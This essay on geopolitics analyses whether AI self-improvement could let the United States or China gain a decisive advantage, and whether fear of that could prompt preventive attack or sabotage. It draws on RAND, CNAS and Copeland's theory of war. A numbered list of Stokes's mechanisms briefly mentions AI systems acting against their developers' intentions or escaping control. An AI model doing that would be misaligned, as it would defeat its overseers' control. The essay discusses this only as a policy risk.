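Patel expected superintelligence to take most of a decade until the results in mathematics changed his mind. He now thinks AI will match the best human AI researchers within a couple of years, perhaps within months, and the best experts in every field by 2030. He argues that AI companies mainly want to know whether a method works, and they can find out by trying it. Much of the work is therefore persistent searching through combinations of known ideas, which AI already does very well in mathematics. Patel's example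 is the transformer, the design behind today's language models. Most of its ingredients existed before its inventors published it in 2017, and one AI researcher he knows thinks someone could have put them together two years earlier.

The comparison with mathematics is limited because a computer can check a proof quickly and with little computing power, whereas a large training experiment takes weeks and many chips. Ord adds that much recent progress has come from training on tasks whose answers a computer can check, so AI may stop improving where no such check exists. Even Patel, in *Responding to objections to recursive self-improvement* (2026), calls it "totally wrong" to think a system like GPT-6 could automate all office work. If he is right about both AI research and office work, AI research could speed up greatly while the rest of the economy hardly changed.

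In *AI researchers debate what we should do next* (Patel, 2026), Ege Erdil put the chance that an intelligence explosion produces AI better than any human expert before 2029 at about 20 per cent, and Daniel Kokotajlo put it at more than 50 per cent. Erdil's median date for full automation is 2040. According to *On Dwarkesh Patel's November 2026 Podcast With Paul Christiano* (Mowshowitz, 2026), the safety researcher Paul Christiano sees a one-in-three chance that, without a slowdown, AI powerful enough to overthrow the government arrives within a year. Experts in a large 2023 survey gave an even chance that AI would outperform people at nearly all tasks by 2047.

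The recent forecasts share some of their evidence. Patel relies on METR's assessment. *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (Mowshowitz 2026) does too, and a simple extrapolation there puts full self-improvement less than a year away. If METR's estimate of a doubling is too high, several of these forecasts will weaken. But Erdil and Kokotajlo agree that the difference between 20 and 50 per cent is not huge in practice, since a government could hardly ignore either number.

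### Two states, one year apart

Ord warns that faster self-improvement would widen the gap between a leader and a rival a few months behind. To see when this happens, suppose two states score 120 and 100 on some index of AI capability, and the leader scored 100 a year ago.

- With constant growth, both states grow by 20 per cent a year and the lag stays at one year.
- With growth that speeds up, the growth rate rises in proportion to capability, so *r* is 2. This is slightly more than the equation for *r* allows, so the example exaggerates how soon the explosion comes.
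- With copying, both states grow by 20 per cent a year, and at the end of each year the follower also closes a quarter of the remaining gap by copying the leader's advances, which costs less than discovering them.

The table gives the leader's capability, the follower's, and the gap in brackets. The gaps come from unrounded figures.

| Year | Constant growth | Growth that speeds up | Follower copies |
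|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 120, 100 (20) | 120, 100 (20) | 120, 100 (20) |
| 1 | 144, 120 (24) | 150, 120 (30) | 144, 126 (18) |
| 2 | 173, 144 (29) | 200, 150 (50) | 173, 157 (16) |
| 3 | 207, 173 (35) | 300, 200 (100) | 207, 193 (15) |
| 4 | 249, 207 (41) | 600, 300 (300) | 249, 236 (13) |

Without copying, the gap always equals the leader's gain over the past year. It widens while those yearly gains grow, stays the same if they are constant, and narrows if they shrink. At a constant growth rate, the leader stays 20 per cent ahead. When the growth rate rises, the leader ends up with twice the follower's capability, although the follower is still only a year behind.

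A ceiling can erase even a very large gap. If the leader in the middle column cannot get past 600, the follower reaches 600 a year later and the gap of 300 disappears. The leader therefore has only about a year to turn its lead into a lasting advantage.

At 20 per cent growth, the follower narrows the gap only if it copies more than a sixth of it each year. If it copies only a tenth, the gap widens from 20 to 27 in four years, but the leader's advantage falls from 20 to 12 per cent, so the two governments could look at the same figures and disagree about who is gaining. When growth speeds up, the follower has to copy a growing share of the gap to hold it at 20, from a third in the first year to nearly three-quarters in the fourth.

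The example also assumes that both states have equal compute. In the growth model behind the equation for *r*, progress depends on compute raised to the power λ. If λ is 0.5, a country with seven times its rival's compute and an equally good model improves its model about 2.6 times as fast. The United States has roughly seven times China's compute, though neither country uses all its chips for AI research.

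### From a lead in AI to a lead in income

The RAND study *Decisive Economic Advantage* (Sytsma, 2026) models the second and third steps together. Its leader and follower differ in the quality of their AI, how widely they use it, and how much hardware they have. Better AI encourages wider use, developers learn from wider use how to improve the AI, and the extra income pays for more hardware. Meanwhile, the follower copies technology and invests to catch up. Sytsma ran thousands of simulations, varying the strength of each effect, and the gap closed in only about 20 per cent of them. In roughly 40 to 60 per cent, depending on the assumptions, the leader's income reached 100 times the follower's within 20 years.

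These percentages depend heavily on the range of values Sytsma chose. One number in the model determines whether a lead in AI quality shrinks or grows, and any positive value makes it grow. He drew this number evenly from between −0.3 and 0.5, so it was positive in about five-eighths of the runs. Progress was self-reinforcing in 96 per cent of the hundredfold cases. The simulations show that a small lead could become overwhelming, mainly if there is an intelligence explosion, but they cannot show how likely that is.

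The timing is more interesting for Copeland's theory. Even when AI progress reinforces itself and AI can replace any worker, the modelled income gap takes about ten years on average to reach a hundredfold. The gap grows more slowly in other growth models. RAND's simulations for 2025 to 2045 suggest that embracing AI agents could make an economy grow 3.8 percentage points faster. If one country grew at 5.8 per cent a year and its rival at 2 per cent, the first would need about nineteen years to double its size relative to the rival. This is very fast by the standards of power politics, but it still leaves a rival several years to react.

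### Would population still count?

If AI could do the jobs of workers, engineers and soldiers, a country could expand its workforce by installing chips, and population and education would count for less in its potential power. Sytsma's main model simply adds the two kinds of labour together:

effective labour = human workers + *η* × AI workers

Here *η* (eta) is the ratio of one AI worker's output to one person's. Sytsma lets it range from 1 to 16 because an AI can work about four times as many hours a week as a person and might be up to four times as efficient.

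Suppose one country has 200 million workers and another has 800 million, but the first has seven times as much compute. If AI does the work of 700 million people in the first country and 100 million in the second, each has the equivalent of 900 million workers. If AI does ten times as much work in both, the first country has the equivalent of 7.2 billion workers and the second 1.8 billion, which reverses the second country's original fourfold advantage in labour.

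A large population would then look more like a burden, as it does in Beckley's net measure, and China's would no longer be an advantage. Most of the remaining potential power would come from compute, electricity, raw materials and factories. The United States leads in compute, and China leads in electricity and factories.

Adding AI workers to human ones works only if AI can do every job. As long as it cannot, the people who do the remaining jobs may become more valuable, because a shortage of them would hold back everything else. A country with unlimited AI engineers would still need electricians to wire its data centres and technicians to repair its chip factories, until it had robots that could do both. Education would also keep much of its value while people still choose the research problems and check the results. The White House's *The Revolution of Artificial Intelligence* (2026) notes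 that AI able to perform all human tasks would bring explosive growth, but confines its analysis to narrower systems.

### Why conversion could stay slow

Faster research shortens only the research stage of a project. Suppose a new weapon takes ten years: four for research and design, two for testing, and four for contracts, production and training. If AI makes the first stage ten times as fast, the weapon still takes 6.4 years. Even if research and design took no time, it would take six. To deliver the weapon within a year, AI would have to make the whole process ten times as fast, which would require speeding up the later stages too.

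Some of the later stages are slow for physical reasons. By the estimates Sytsma collected, a chip factory takes 2.5 to 6.5 years to build, and a data centre takes 1.25 to 5.5 years. If an intelligence explosion needed more chips, these construction times would slow it too. Other delays are organisational, because armed forces have to decide what to buy, persuade a legislature to pay for it, and change how their units fight. Perry World House's *International Security and Artificial General Intelligence* argues that political and military realities would make AGI's two advantages over people, better decisions and faster ones, less revolutionary than they sound.

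The Center for a New American Security (CNAS) published a broader version of this argument in August 2026. In *Superpowers and AGI* (2026), Jacob Stokes writes that building AGI "would not automatically convert to geopolitical dominance" for either the United States or China. The AGI would have to be able to do particular valuable tasks, and do them more cheaply than the alternatives. Sometimes the conversion might not work at all. Stokes names five mechanisms through which AGI could change the balance of power, and they fit Copeland's scales unevenly:

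1. AGI could raise economic growth and productive capacity. This adds to economic power, and to military power only after the state has spent the money on arms.
2. It could give one country more influence over the information that people around the world receive. Copeland's scales have no place for this, though it could help a country win or lose allies.
3. It could provide new military capabilities, the most direct route from AI to armed force.
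4. AI systems could act against their developers' intentions on a large scale, or escape control altogether. A leader that rushed to deploy AGI might suffer first.
5. It could have political effects further down the line. Stokes worries about social cohesion, for instance, and recommends programmes to cushion AGI's effects on society.

The last two could weaken the country that gets AGI first, so a lead in AI might speed up its decline. Stokes's central claim is hard to dispute, because no technology has ever turned into power automatically. The claim leaves open how long the conversion would take. That depends on which delays a government can remove. A frightened government can waive procurement rules, accept less testing and order civilian factories to make weapons, as governments did in both world wars, but it still needs time to build factories and train crews. AI might shorten both by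 designing weapons that existing factories can make.

If AI does the research, potential power will probably become military power faster, with the largest speed-up in software. Drones and other simple weapons might follow within a year or two in a country with spare factories, which favours China. Submarines, missile defences and new chip factories would probably still take years, even with perfect designs.

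### What a rival would be able to see

Before 1914, foreign governments could count Russia's new railways and regiments. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung, 2026) points out that AI is much harder to count than planes or missiles, so governments are likely to disagree about how it changes the balance of power. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) reports that measurement is getting harder even for specialists. A foreign intelligence service would normally know less about an AI company than METR, which had 11 weeks of access to a cooperative one and still could not tell whether that company's progress had sped up by a tenth or nearly tripled.

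A rival might therefore miss the research stage entirely and notice only when production began. For the ten-year weapon, it would lose the four years of warning that research and design used to give, but it could still watch tests and factories. A cyberweapon needs no factory, so the first sign might be the attack itself. In *Demonstrating Restraint*, Patell and Guest (2026) doubt that AI will give any state a decisive strategic advantage, but they think rivals who fear one might still attack to prevent it. A government that cannot see the other side's progress has to judge the threat from very little evidence.

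## When the loss of an AI lead would look inevitable to leaders

Leaders act on what they believe about the balance of power, and those beliefs may rest on poor measurements. The political scientist Aaron Friedberg showed this in *The Weary Titan* (1988), a study of how British officials judged their country's decline between 1895 and 1905. Nobody in the government assessed British power as a whole. The Treasury worried about the cost of the Boer War, the Admiralty compared fleets, and army planners calculated how many soldiers Russia could send towards India by rail. National product was not yet a regular statistic, so ministers assessing the economy mostly argued about trade.

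In 1903 Joseph Chamberlain, the colonial secretary, began campaigning for tariffs, citing stagnant exports as evidence that British industry was losing ground. Free traders answered with other figures, such as Britain's earnings from shipping and foreign investment. Both sets of figures could be right, but neither measured how productive British factories were compared with German and American ones.

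The navy had a clearer measure, the two-power standard, which required Britain to have as many battleships as the next two strongest navies combined. This became harder to meet as more countries built fleets, and after 1901 the Admiralty in practice left the American navy out of the comparison. This was sensible, since war with the United States was unlikely, but it meant the standard no longer counted the country that was overtaking Britain.

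Britain responded piecemeal, allying with Japan in 1902 and reaching an agreement with France in 1904. It never had to decide whether its decline was deep and inevitable. Copeland's theory requires leaders to conclude this, and the British case suggests that they may not do so even when the decline is real. To reach that conclusion, they have to notice a trend, agree that it matters, and give up on the remedies.

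### Why AI is harder to count than ships

A rival's AI strength is harder to judge than its naval strength once was. Foreign attachés could watch a battleship being built over several years, and naval yearbooks printed its guns and armour. An AI model is a file, and an outsider cannot tell how many copies are running or what they are doing. Rendall and colleagues add that existing tests of what models can do are imprecise and often wrong, and that a state might enter a confrontation without knowing that its opponent has already broken into its computer systems. Because of this uncertainty, both governments could go to war expecting to win.

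Companies own most of the best AI models, so governments also have to decide whose models to count toward a country's power. Patell and Guest cite research on how Chinese military writers reacted to AlphaGo, DeepMind's program that beat the best human players of the board game Go. The writers treated DeepMind's abilities as an extension of American state power. American officials might think this is exaggerated because the Pentagon buys software slowly, but Chinese leaders will plan around their own country's estimates.

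The political scientist Sarah Kreps, in her chapter of a collection with colleagues, worries that a long period of ambiguity before AGI would make miscalculation more likely. Faster progress would shorten that period, but it would also leave a government less time to find a remedy once it understood its position, so it might not make leaders calmer.

Some signs of decline are much better evidence than others. Suppose American leaders think there is a 20 per cent chance that China's base for AI is overtaking theirs. Suppose also that a Chinese model has a 60 per cent chance of topping the rankings in any given year if China's base is overtaking, and a 30 per cent chance if it isn't. One year with a Chinese model on top should raise the leaders' estimate from 20 to 33 per cent, and three in a row should raise it to 67 per cent, if the results are independent. If a Chinese company instead builds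 a working EUV lithography machine, and the chance of that was 50 per cent if China's base was overtaking and 2 per cent if it wasn't, that event alone should raise the estimate from 20 to 86 per cent.

These numbers are invented, but their order is probably right. A new model at the top of the rankings is weaker evidence than a lithography machine but gets far more public attention, so leaders could easily panic over the model and miss the stronger evidence.

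### Five ways to lose a lead

The table compares five possible changes by how far the losing side would fall, how certain the fall would look, and what that side could still do. The first four are described from the American point of view and the last from the Chinese one.

| Change | Depth | Inevitability | Remedies left |
|---|---|---|---|
| China copies American models but lacks chips | Shallow | High for each model, low for the lead as a whole | Restrict access, protect weights, use the larger stock of chips |
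| China matches American chips in quality and volume | Down to rough parity | Low until Chinese factories overcome their main limits, then high | Better designs, new factories begun early |
| China also has more electricity and industry | Well below parity | High | Allies, a larger grid, arms control |
| The United States loses access to Taiwan's factories | Small at first, then growing | Uncertain | Factories elsewhere |
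| American AI improves itself, as seen from China | Possibly total | High if copying stops working | Copying, a bargain, interference |

Suppose Chinese developers could copy every American model on the day it came out. American companies would lose the months in which they alone have a new capability, and some of the profit from it. China would have equally good models, but American companies would still have about seven times as much computing capacity, so they could run about seven copies of a model for every Chinese copy and do more experiments to develop the next one. They could also respond quickly, because a company needs only weeks to cut off customers who harvest its model's answers. So even if American leaders were certain that China would copy every model, they would have no reason to expect a deep decline. The main exception is a capability that needs few chips to do harm, such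 as a practical way to break a common cipher.

Equal chip production would be much more serious because installed chips lose their importance quickly. In the earlier example, new chips make up 60 per cent of the world's stock at the end of each year. The United States starts with 72 per cent of the stock and China with 10 per cent, and each then gets 41 per cent of each year's new chips.

| | Start | After 1 year | After 2 years | After 3 years |
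|---|---|---|---|---|
| American share | 72% | 53% | 46% | 43% |
| Chinese share | 10% | 29% | 36% | 39% |

A lead of seven to one almost disappears in three years. Chip factories take years to build, so an American factory begun when Chinese production caught up would probably open too late to save the lead. Spending would not restore the lead for long if China could spend as much.

American leaders would have some warning, however. China would first need better lithography machines and far more high-bandwidth memory, and then several years to build factories around them. The decline would probably start to look inevitable during those years, while the United States still had most of the world's compute. Under Copeland's theory, this situation is dangerous. But if nothing else changed, the decline would stop near parity, and the United States lived with rough nuclear parity with the Soviet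 Union for about two decades.

If China had enough good chips, electricity could become the main limit on compute, and the United States would then lose its lead and fall behind China. If each country gave a tenth of its 2024 electricity to data centres, China's would get 1,000 TWh and those in the United States 440 TWh. With equally efficient chips, China would run about 2.3 times as much compute as the United States. To match the electricity China added in 2024, the United States would have to expand its generation by almost 14 per cent in one year. China also has more factories to build the robots and missiles an AI designs.

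This case is the closest to Germany's position in 1914. The rival would have the larger base and could match any increase in spending, and the most useful remedies would take a decade or more. One large difference is that Germany had no way to match Russia's population, while the United States can build power stations and has rich allies whose industry could add to its own. Another is that the United States has nuclear weapons, so its leaders would face a loss of influence and allies in Asia, not conquest. If they did something dangerous, they would be more likely to start a crisis, for instance over China's access to a vital import, than to choose war.

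A blockade of Taiwan could cut off most American chip supplies within days. The United States would lose little power at first, because it would keep its installed chips. Whether its lead survived would depend on which side built factories faster. The United States would recover if Huawei's output grew slowly, but if that output soon grew tenfold, Huawei could match the American stock of chips before most replacement factories opened.

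The oil embargo of 1941 put Japan under a similar deadline, and its leaders chose war. American leaders would have more time than Japan's did, because an army burns its oil while a data centre can use the same chips for years. The best remedy is to move chip production out of Taiwan before any crisis, but Beijing might take the move as preparation for war, or conclude that Washington would soon have less reason to defend the island. Rendall and colleagues think an AI race would make it more likely that a crisis over Taiwan turned into war.

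The last case looks different because the state that fears decline is already behind. If an American AI began to speed up its own development, China's position would look bad on each of the tests for decline. The United States would have the larger base, China could not buy the chips it needed to catch up, and its own chip industry would take years to supply them. Chinese leaders who expected the United States to gain a decisive strategic advantage would expect a deeper decline than leaders in any of the other four cases.

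China's leaders might not see the loss as inevitable. Delaney, in *Crucial Considerations in ASI Deterrence*, notes that influential people in China are more likely than their American counterparts to doubt that today's kind of language model can lead to superintelligence. Chinese leaders could be taken by surprise, or could follow American progress closely and still fail to predict what it would mean. If the acceleration in AI progress took weeks, China might have no time to respond. If it took months to years, Delaney thinks China would probably have time to notice and respond, and if it took many years, China could probably keep up by copying.

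Delaney thinks there is about a 70 per cent chance that China would expect to be almost completely disempowered if the United States alone built superintelligence. By disempowered, he means that the Communist Party would lose power or China would stop being a great power. The main reason for doubt is China's nuclear arsenal, which even a superintelligent AI would struggle to neutralise before China noticed. Chinese leaders might also expect to steal the model.

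### Burdette and Demelash on preventive attack

The most direct study of whether such fears could lead to war comes from RAND. Burdette and Demelash, in *The Risks of Preventive Attack in the Race for Advanced Artificial Intelligence*, a working paper from May 2025, asked whether states might use force to gain the advantages of AGI or to deny them to a rival. Clark, in *Import AI 430*, a newsletter by one of Anthropic's founders, quotes the four variables in their framework:

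- the characteristics of the expected shift in the balance of power
- how effective different preventive strategies would be
- what those strategies would cost
- how inevitable leaders think a conflict with the rival is, counting both war and excessive demands that the rival might make once it is stronger.

The first variable covers much of what Copeland means by depth. Burdette and Demelash find that the danger is high if leaders believe AGI will bring explosive growth and decisive military advantages, and highest if they also expect the change to be fast and the first state to develop AGI to keep its advantage. Slow adoption would make leaders less afraid, because they would have time to catch up. Ding's argument that technologies spread slowly is therefore a reason to worry less about war as well as about growth.

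A preventive strategy's chance of success and likely losses determine how attractive it is compared with remedies short of war. The fourth variable, the rival's expected hostility, has no equivalent in Copeland's theory. He asks whether *decline* looks inevitable and assumes that leaders can never be sure what a stronger rival will want. Burdette and Demelash let expected hostility vary, as Levy does. This seems right for AI, because Britain would not attack the United States to stop it from building AGI, however far behind Britain fell.

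The published version, *Evaluating the Risks of Preventive Attack in the Race for Advanced AI* (2025), applies the framework to three scenarios for preventive military action. It concludes that the probability of war is low in absolute terms, but that an attack seems more likely when a state wants to preserve its monopoly on AGI than when it wants to prevent a rival from getting one.

A state with AGI may be more likely to attack than a state without it, even though the latter has more to fear. The state without AGI would have to believe that AGI was close, that it would be decisive, and that an attack would stop it, and it would be attacking a country that might already be stronger. A state that had AGI would know what the technology could do and how much it stood to lose when others caught up. It might also expect its new weapons or cyber capabilities to let it attack with fewer losses.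 Copeland's central claim applies here because a state about to lose its monopoly on AGI is a dominant state in decline.

The self-improvement case, one of the five, describes a trailing state's fear, but Burdette and Demelash consider a trailing state less likely to attack than a leading one. If the leader's AI gave it a large military advantage, the more dangerous moment might come a year or two later, when the follower was about to get the same AI and the leader could still stop it. A large advantage that everyone expected to be brief would then be more dangerous than a small one or one that nobody could hope to end.

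### Would rivals act against a bid for dominance?

Hendrycks and colleagues expect the trailing state to be much less passive. They argue that if any state made an aggressive bid for sole dominance in AI, its rivals would sabotage the project before it succeeded, and that states that foresaw this would not try. They call this arrangement Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, after mutual assured destruction in nuclear deterrence.

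Patell and Guest place Hendrycks and colleagues at the high end of opinion on how likely preventive conflict is, and Burdette at the low end. The two views differ partly because Burdette and Demelash focus mainly on military attack, while Hendrycks and colleagues consider sabotage, which can be secret, deniable and limited to computers. Both views are consistent with frequent sabotage and no war. But a state cannot be sure that its rival will accept even limited sabotage without striking back.

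The RAND analyst Michael Mazarr doubts that the threat would deter anyone. In *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence*, he argues that neither country could hit hundreds of AI-related targets in the other's territory without using nuclear weapons. He also finds it hard to imagine that intelligence about a rival's AI could be reliable enough to justify starting a war. The second objection is strong if leaders demand good evidence before they act, but German leaders went to war in 1914 without any intelligence that Russia would turn hostile.

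Delaney breaks the argument of Hendrycks and colleagues into three steps and estimates the probability of each. He puts the chance that China would expect disempowerment at 70 per cent. If it did, he thinks there is a 60 per cent chance that it would act and delay American AI by at least six months. If that happened, he thinks there is a 60 per cent chance that the United States would back down. Multiplying the three gives about 25 per cent for the whole sequence.

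The same figures imply a 17 per cent chance that China acts effectively and the United States does *not* back down. A major war would be most likely in this case, and 17 per cent is hard to call low. The figures are Delaney's guesses, and they treat the steps as largely independent. Even so, they show that someone who thinks deterrence will probably fail can still expect the attempt to be quite dangerous. *Equilibrium Strategies on the Path to Artificial General Intelligence* (Root, 2026) finds that the option of a pre-emptive strike also makes the contest less stable in its game models.

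Rendall and colleagues, who cite Copeland's book, give reasons for worry but also for doubt. Superintelligence is still theoretical, and leaders with no experience of it may dismiss it as science fiction. Eliminating a rival's AI programme may be impossible. China and the United States both have nuclear weapons, and it is hard to imagine either going to war over something that looks as harmless as a company training a model.

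They worry that a government might still *risk* nuclear war to avoid living under a rival with a decisive strategic advantage, as the United States risked it over Cuba in 1962. They think this would be especially likely if the rival's AI were visibly going through an intelligence explosion. Copeland draws the same distinction between choosing war and starting a crisis that might lead to one.

Nuclear weapons seem the most durable reason for doubt. Disbelief in superintelligence seems the least durable, because one dramatic demonstration could end it, and AI has already solved mathematical problems that people had failed to solve for generations. A government that stopped thinking of superintelligence as science fiction would then have to assess the threat very quickly, perhaps during a crisis.

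### Can the leader make decline less frightening?

The leading state could try to ease the trailing state's fear by promising not to use its AI to destroy it. Patell and Guest call this a strategy of restraint. The commitment problem makes the promise hard to believe, and they describe two ways AI makes the problem worse. A country that became overwhelmingly powerful would care much less about the penalties that restrain it today. Its intentions could also change, because elections bring in new leaders and power may change the people who have it.

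A public promise is credible only if the leader would lose more by breaking it than he could gain. If an American president would lose 10 units of reputation by breaking a promise, but an aggressive president could gain 100 by exploiting superior AI, rivals can't rely on the promise, because an aggressive president would make it too and break it later. Patell and Guest therefore also consider measures that would make it difficult or impossible for the United States to destroy a rival. One of their proposals is to write respect for other countries' sovereignty into the rules that govern how AI models behave. A rival would still need some way to check that the rules were in force.

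The promise does not have to be perfect, though. Chinese leaders may doubt that a decisive advantage is possible, that the United States is about to get one, and that it would use one to threaten China's survival. If they gave each of these a 50 per cent chance, given the ones before it, they would put the overall danger at 12.5 per cent. Reassurance that cut the last figure from 50 to 20 per cent would reduce the overall danger to 5 per cent, which might be enough to make waiting the better choice. They might also expect to catch up eventually, in which case the promise would only have to hold until then.

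Accepting this kind of limit has a Cold War precedent. Patell and Guest note that the United States at times designed its nuclear forces to keep the balance stable rather than to maximize its chance of winning a nuclear war. It did so for its own safety, without having to trust the Soviet Union's good intentions.

Another approach is to make an attack less useful. Burdette and Demelash suggest spreading AI development over many well-protected data centres rather than a few vulnerable ones. Frelinger and Mueller (2026), in *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability*, argue that the United States should prioritise avoiding disaster, whoever reaches AGI first. They recommend a more resilient AI industry and better defences against a rival's AI-enabled weapons. These measures would help a state survive whether it is attacked while ahead or is behind a rival.

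A well-protected American programme would also be harder to stop, however, so China might see its own decline as more inevitable even as an attack became less attractive. In the bargaining model, protection raises both *q* and the cost of war. The effect on the cost of war is probably larger between nuclear powers, but protection would work better with reassurance than alone.

### What American leaders say and do

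Rendall and colleagues quote President Trump as declaring "WHOEVER WINS AI, WINS!" and as saying that the United States is leading China "and will continue to do so". A leader who believed both that an AI lead is decisive and that the United States will keep it would have no motive for a preventive war, because he would not expect to decline. The danger would arise if he began to doubt the American lead but still thought that the winner takes everything.

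Others in the US also treat the lead as something the country could lose. In 2024 the US-China Economic and Security Review Commission, which advises Congress, recommended a programme like the Manhattan Project to reach AGI. Mark Zuckerberg, Meta's chief executive, wrote in August 2026 about the importance of actions that "slow geopolitical rivals". Rendall and colleagues note that much of the lobbying comes from technology companies, which know more about AI than the public does and profit from competitive policies. This is a reason to check their warnings, though they could still be right.

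American policy does not consistently treat the AI lead as decisive or at risk of being lost. A government that believed every good chip in China brought an irreversible defeat closer would hardly have approved H200 sales in return for a quarter of the proceeds. Rendall and colleagues, writing in October 2026, cite the repeated loosening of export controls as evidence that Washington has not consistently adopted a racing posture. A rule from November 2026 is evidence against this, because it restricted Chinese companies' use of rented chips abroad.

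Policy on AI workers is just as mixed. The administration wants "global AI dominance", but it has made it harder for companies to hire the foreign researchers on whom American AI depends. In early 2025 its cost-cutting drive targeted all probationary federal employees, which Rendall and colleagues say led to the dismissal of most of the government's AI staff. They also see less secrecy and control over technology than there was in the nuclear arms race.

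Taken together, these decisions look like those of a government that values its lead and thinks it could make up most losses. Officials protect chips more than people, and they will trade some protection for revenue. German leaders in 1914, by contrast, thought that no reform could save their position. These decisions may also result from departments pursuing different goals with different measures, as in Britain around 1900.

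### What Chinese leaders say and do

American and Chinese behaviour is hard to compare because China's government publishes less about its deliberations. *Red Kraken*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, describes a speech in which Xi Jinping presented Beijing as the leader of a new global AI order, and interprets it as a declaration that China intends to dominate the United States in the AI race. But a country could lead a global order by setting standards and supplying cheap AI to other countries, without being first to superintelligence.

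Rendall and colleagues find that China does not obviously talk or act, at least in public, as if it were trying to beat the United States to superintelligence. They quote the researcher Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, who concludes that the story of such a race is "almost entirely constructed and promoted by US-associated actors". Public silence is fairly weak evidence, because a government with a secret programme would also keep quiet. China's visible policies are better evidence, and they focus on other things.

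Beijing seems to think that China can catch up with American models over time, and that dependence on foreign chips is the more serious weakness. Its AI+ policy is about adoption, and its regulators banned two weaker Nvidia chips, which left Chinese companies with less compute. If Beijing thought the next year would decide everything, it would let those companies buy every chip they could get.

This is reassuring for now, but it may not last. If Chinese leaders came to believe that an American AI was improving itself, the years they have allowed for building a chip industry would seem too long. Rendall and colleagues also warn that American talk of a race could push China into joining one. American leaders would then take China's response as proof they had been right.

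### What policy exercises add

Policy exercises can show how people reason about a loss of position before it happens. *Infinite Potential* (Predd, Chessen and Smith, 2025) reports on six runs of a RAND exercise called Two Moonshots, in which participants advised an imaginary American president. They first learned from intelligence reports that the Chinese Communist Party had decided to spend $200 billion on reaching AGI within 12 months. Then a leading American company announced that it had crossed a threshold it regarded as AGI, and asked for direct government support.

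Much of the participants' disagreement about how to respond came from their beliefs about AGI. Those who thought the first country to get AGI would gain a lasting advantage favoured a more aggressive response, which would have required bypassing the government's usual procedures. This belief also affected how seriously they considered helping American developers in ways that could destabilise relations with China. Participants who worried more about threats to humanity than about falling behind were willing to give up some of the American advantage to reach an understanding with China.

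Participants also had to judge whether a 12-month timetable was realistic and whether the American company had really built AGI. They wanted the government to be able to find out quickly whether AGI gave its first owner a durable advantage. They therefore wanted a measure of how deep and inevitable a decline would be, but did not have one.

This result agrees with the RAND study of preventive attack, in which the same belief in a lasting first-mover advantage makes force more attractive. It also gives some support to Frelinger and Mueller, who see the expectation of such an advantage as a danger in itself. But the Two Moonshots participants recommended faster development, more energy and better access to data, all of which stop short of war. Their urgency shows that people will break with routine when they fear decline, but it does not show that they would attack.

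Six runs with American participants are a small sample, and none of the participants faced real consequences. Girven, also of RAND, says that these exercises are meant to help people prepare, not to predict what will happen. They are better evidence of how participants' beliefs relate to the advice they give than of what a real president would decide.

They provide even less evidence about how Beijing would judge its own decline. In the CSIS exercise, members of two congressional committees played Washington in a cyber crisis set in 2027. An AI agent trained on Chinese doctrine and more than 150 documented Chinese cyber operations played Beijing. Such an agent may imitate how China conducts a cyber campaign, but past operations contain little information about what Chinese leaders would do if they thought their country was about to fall behind for good.
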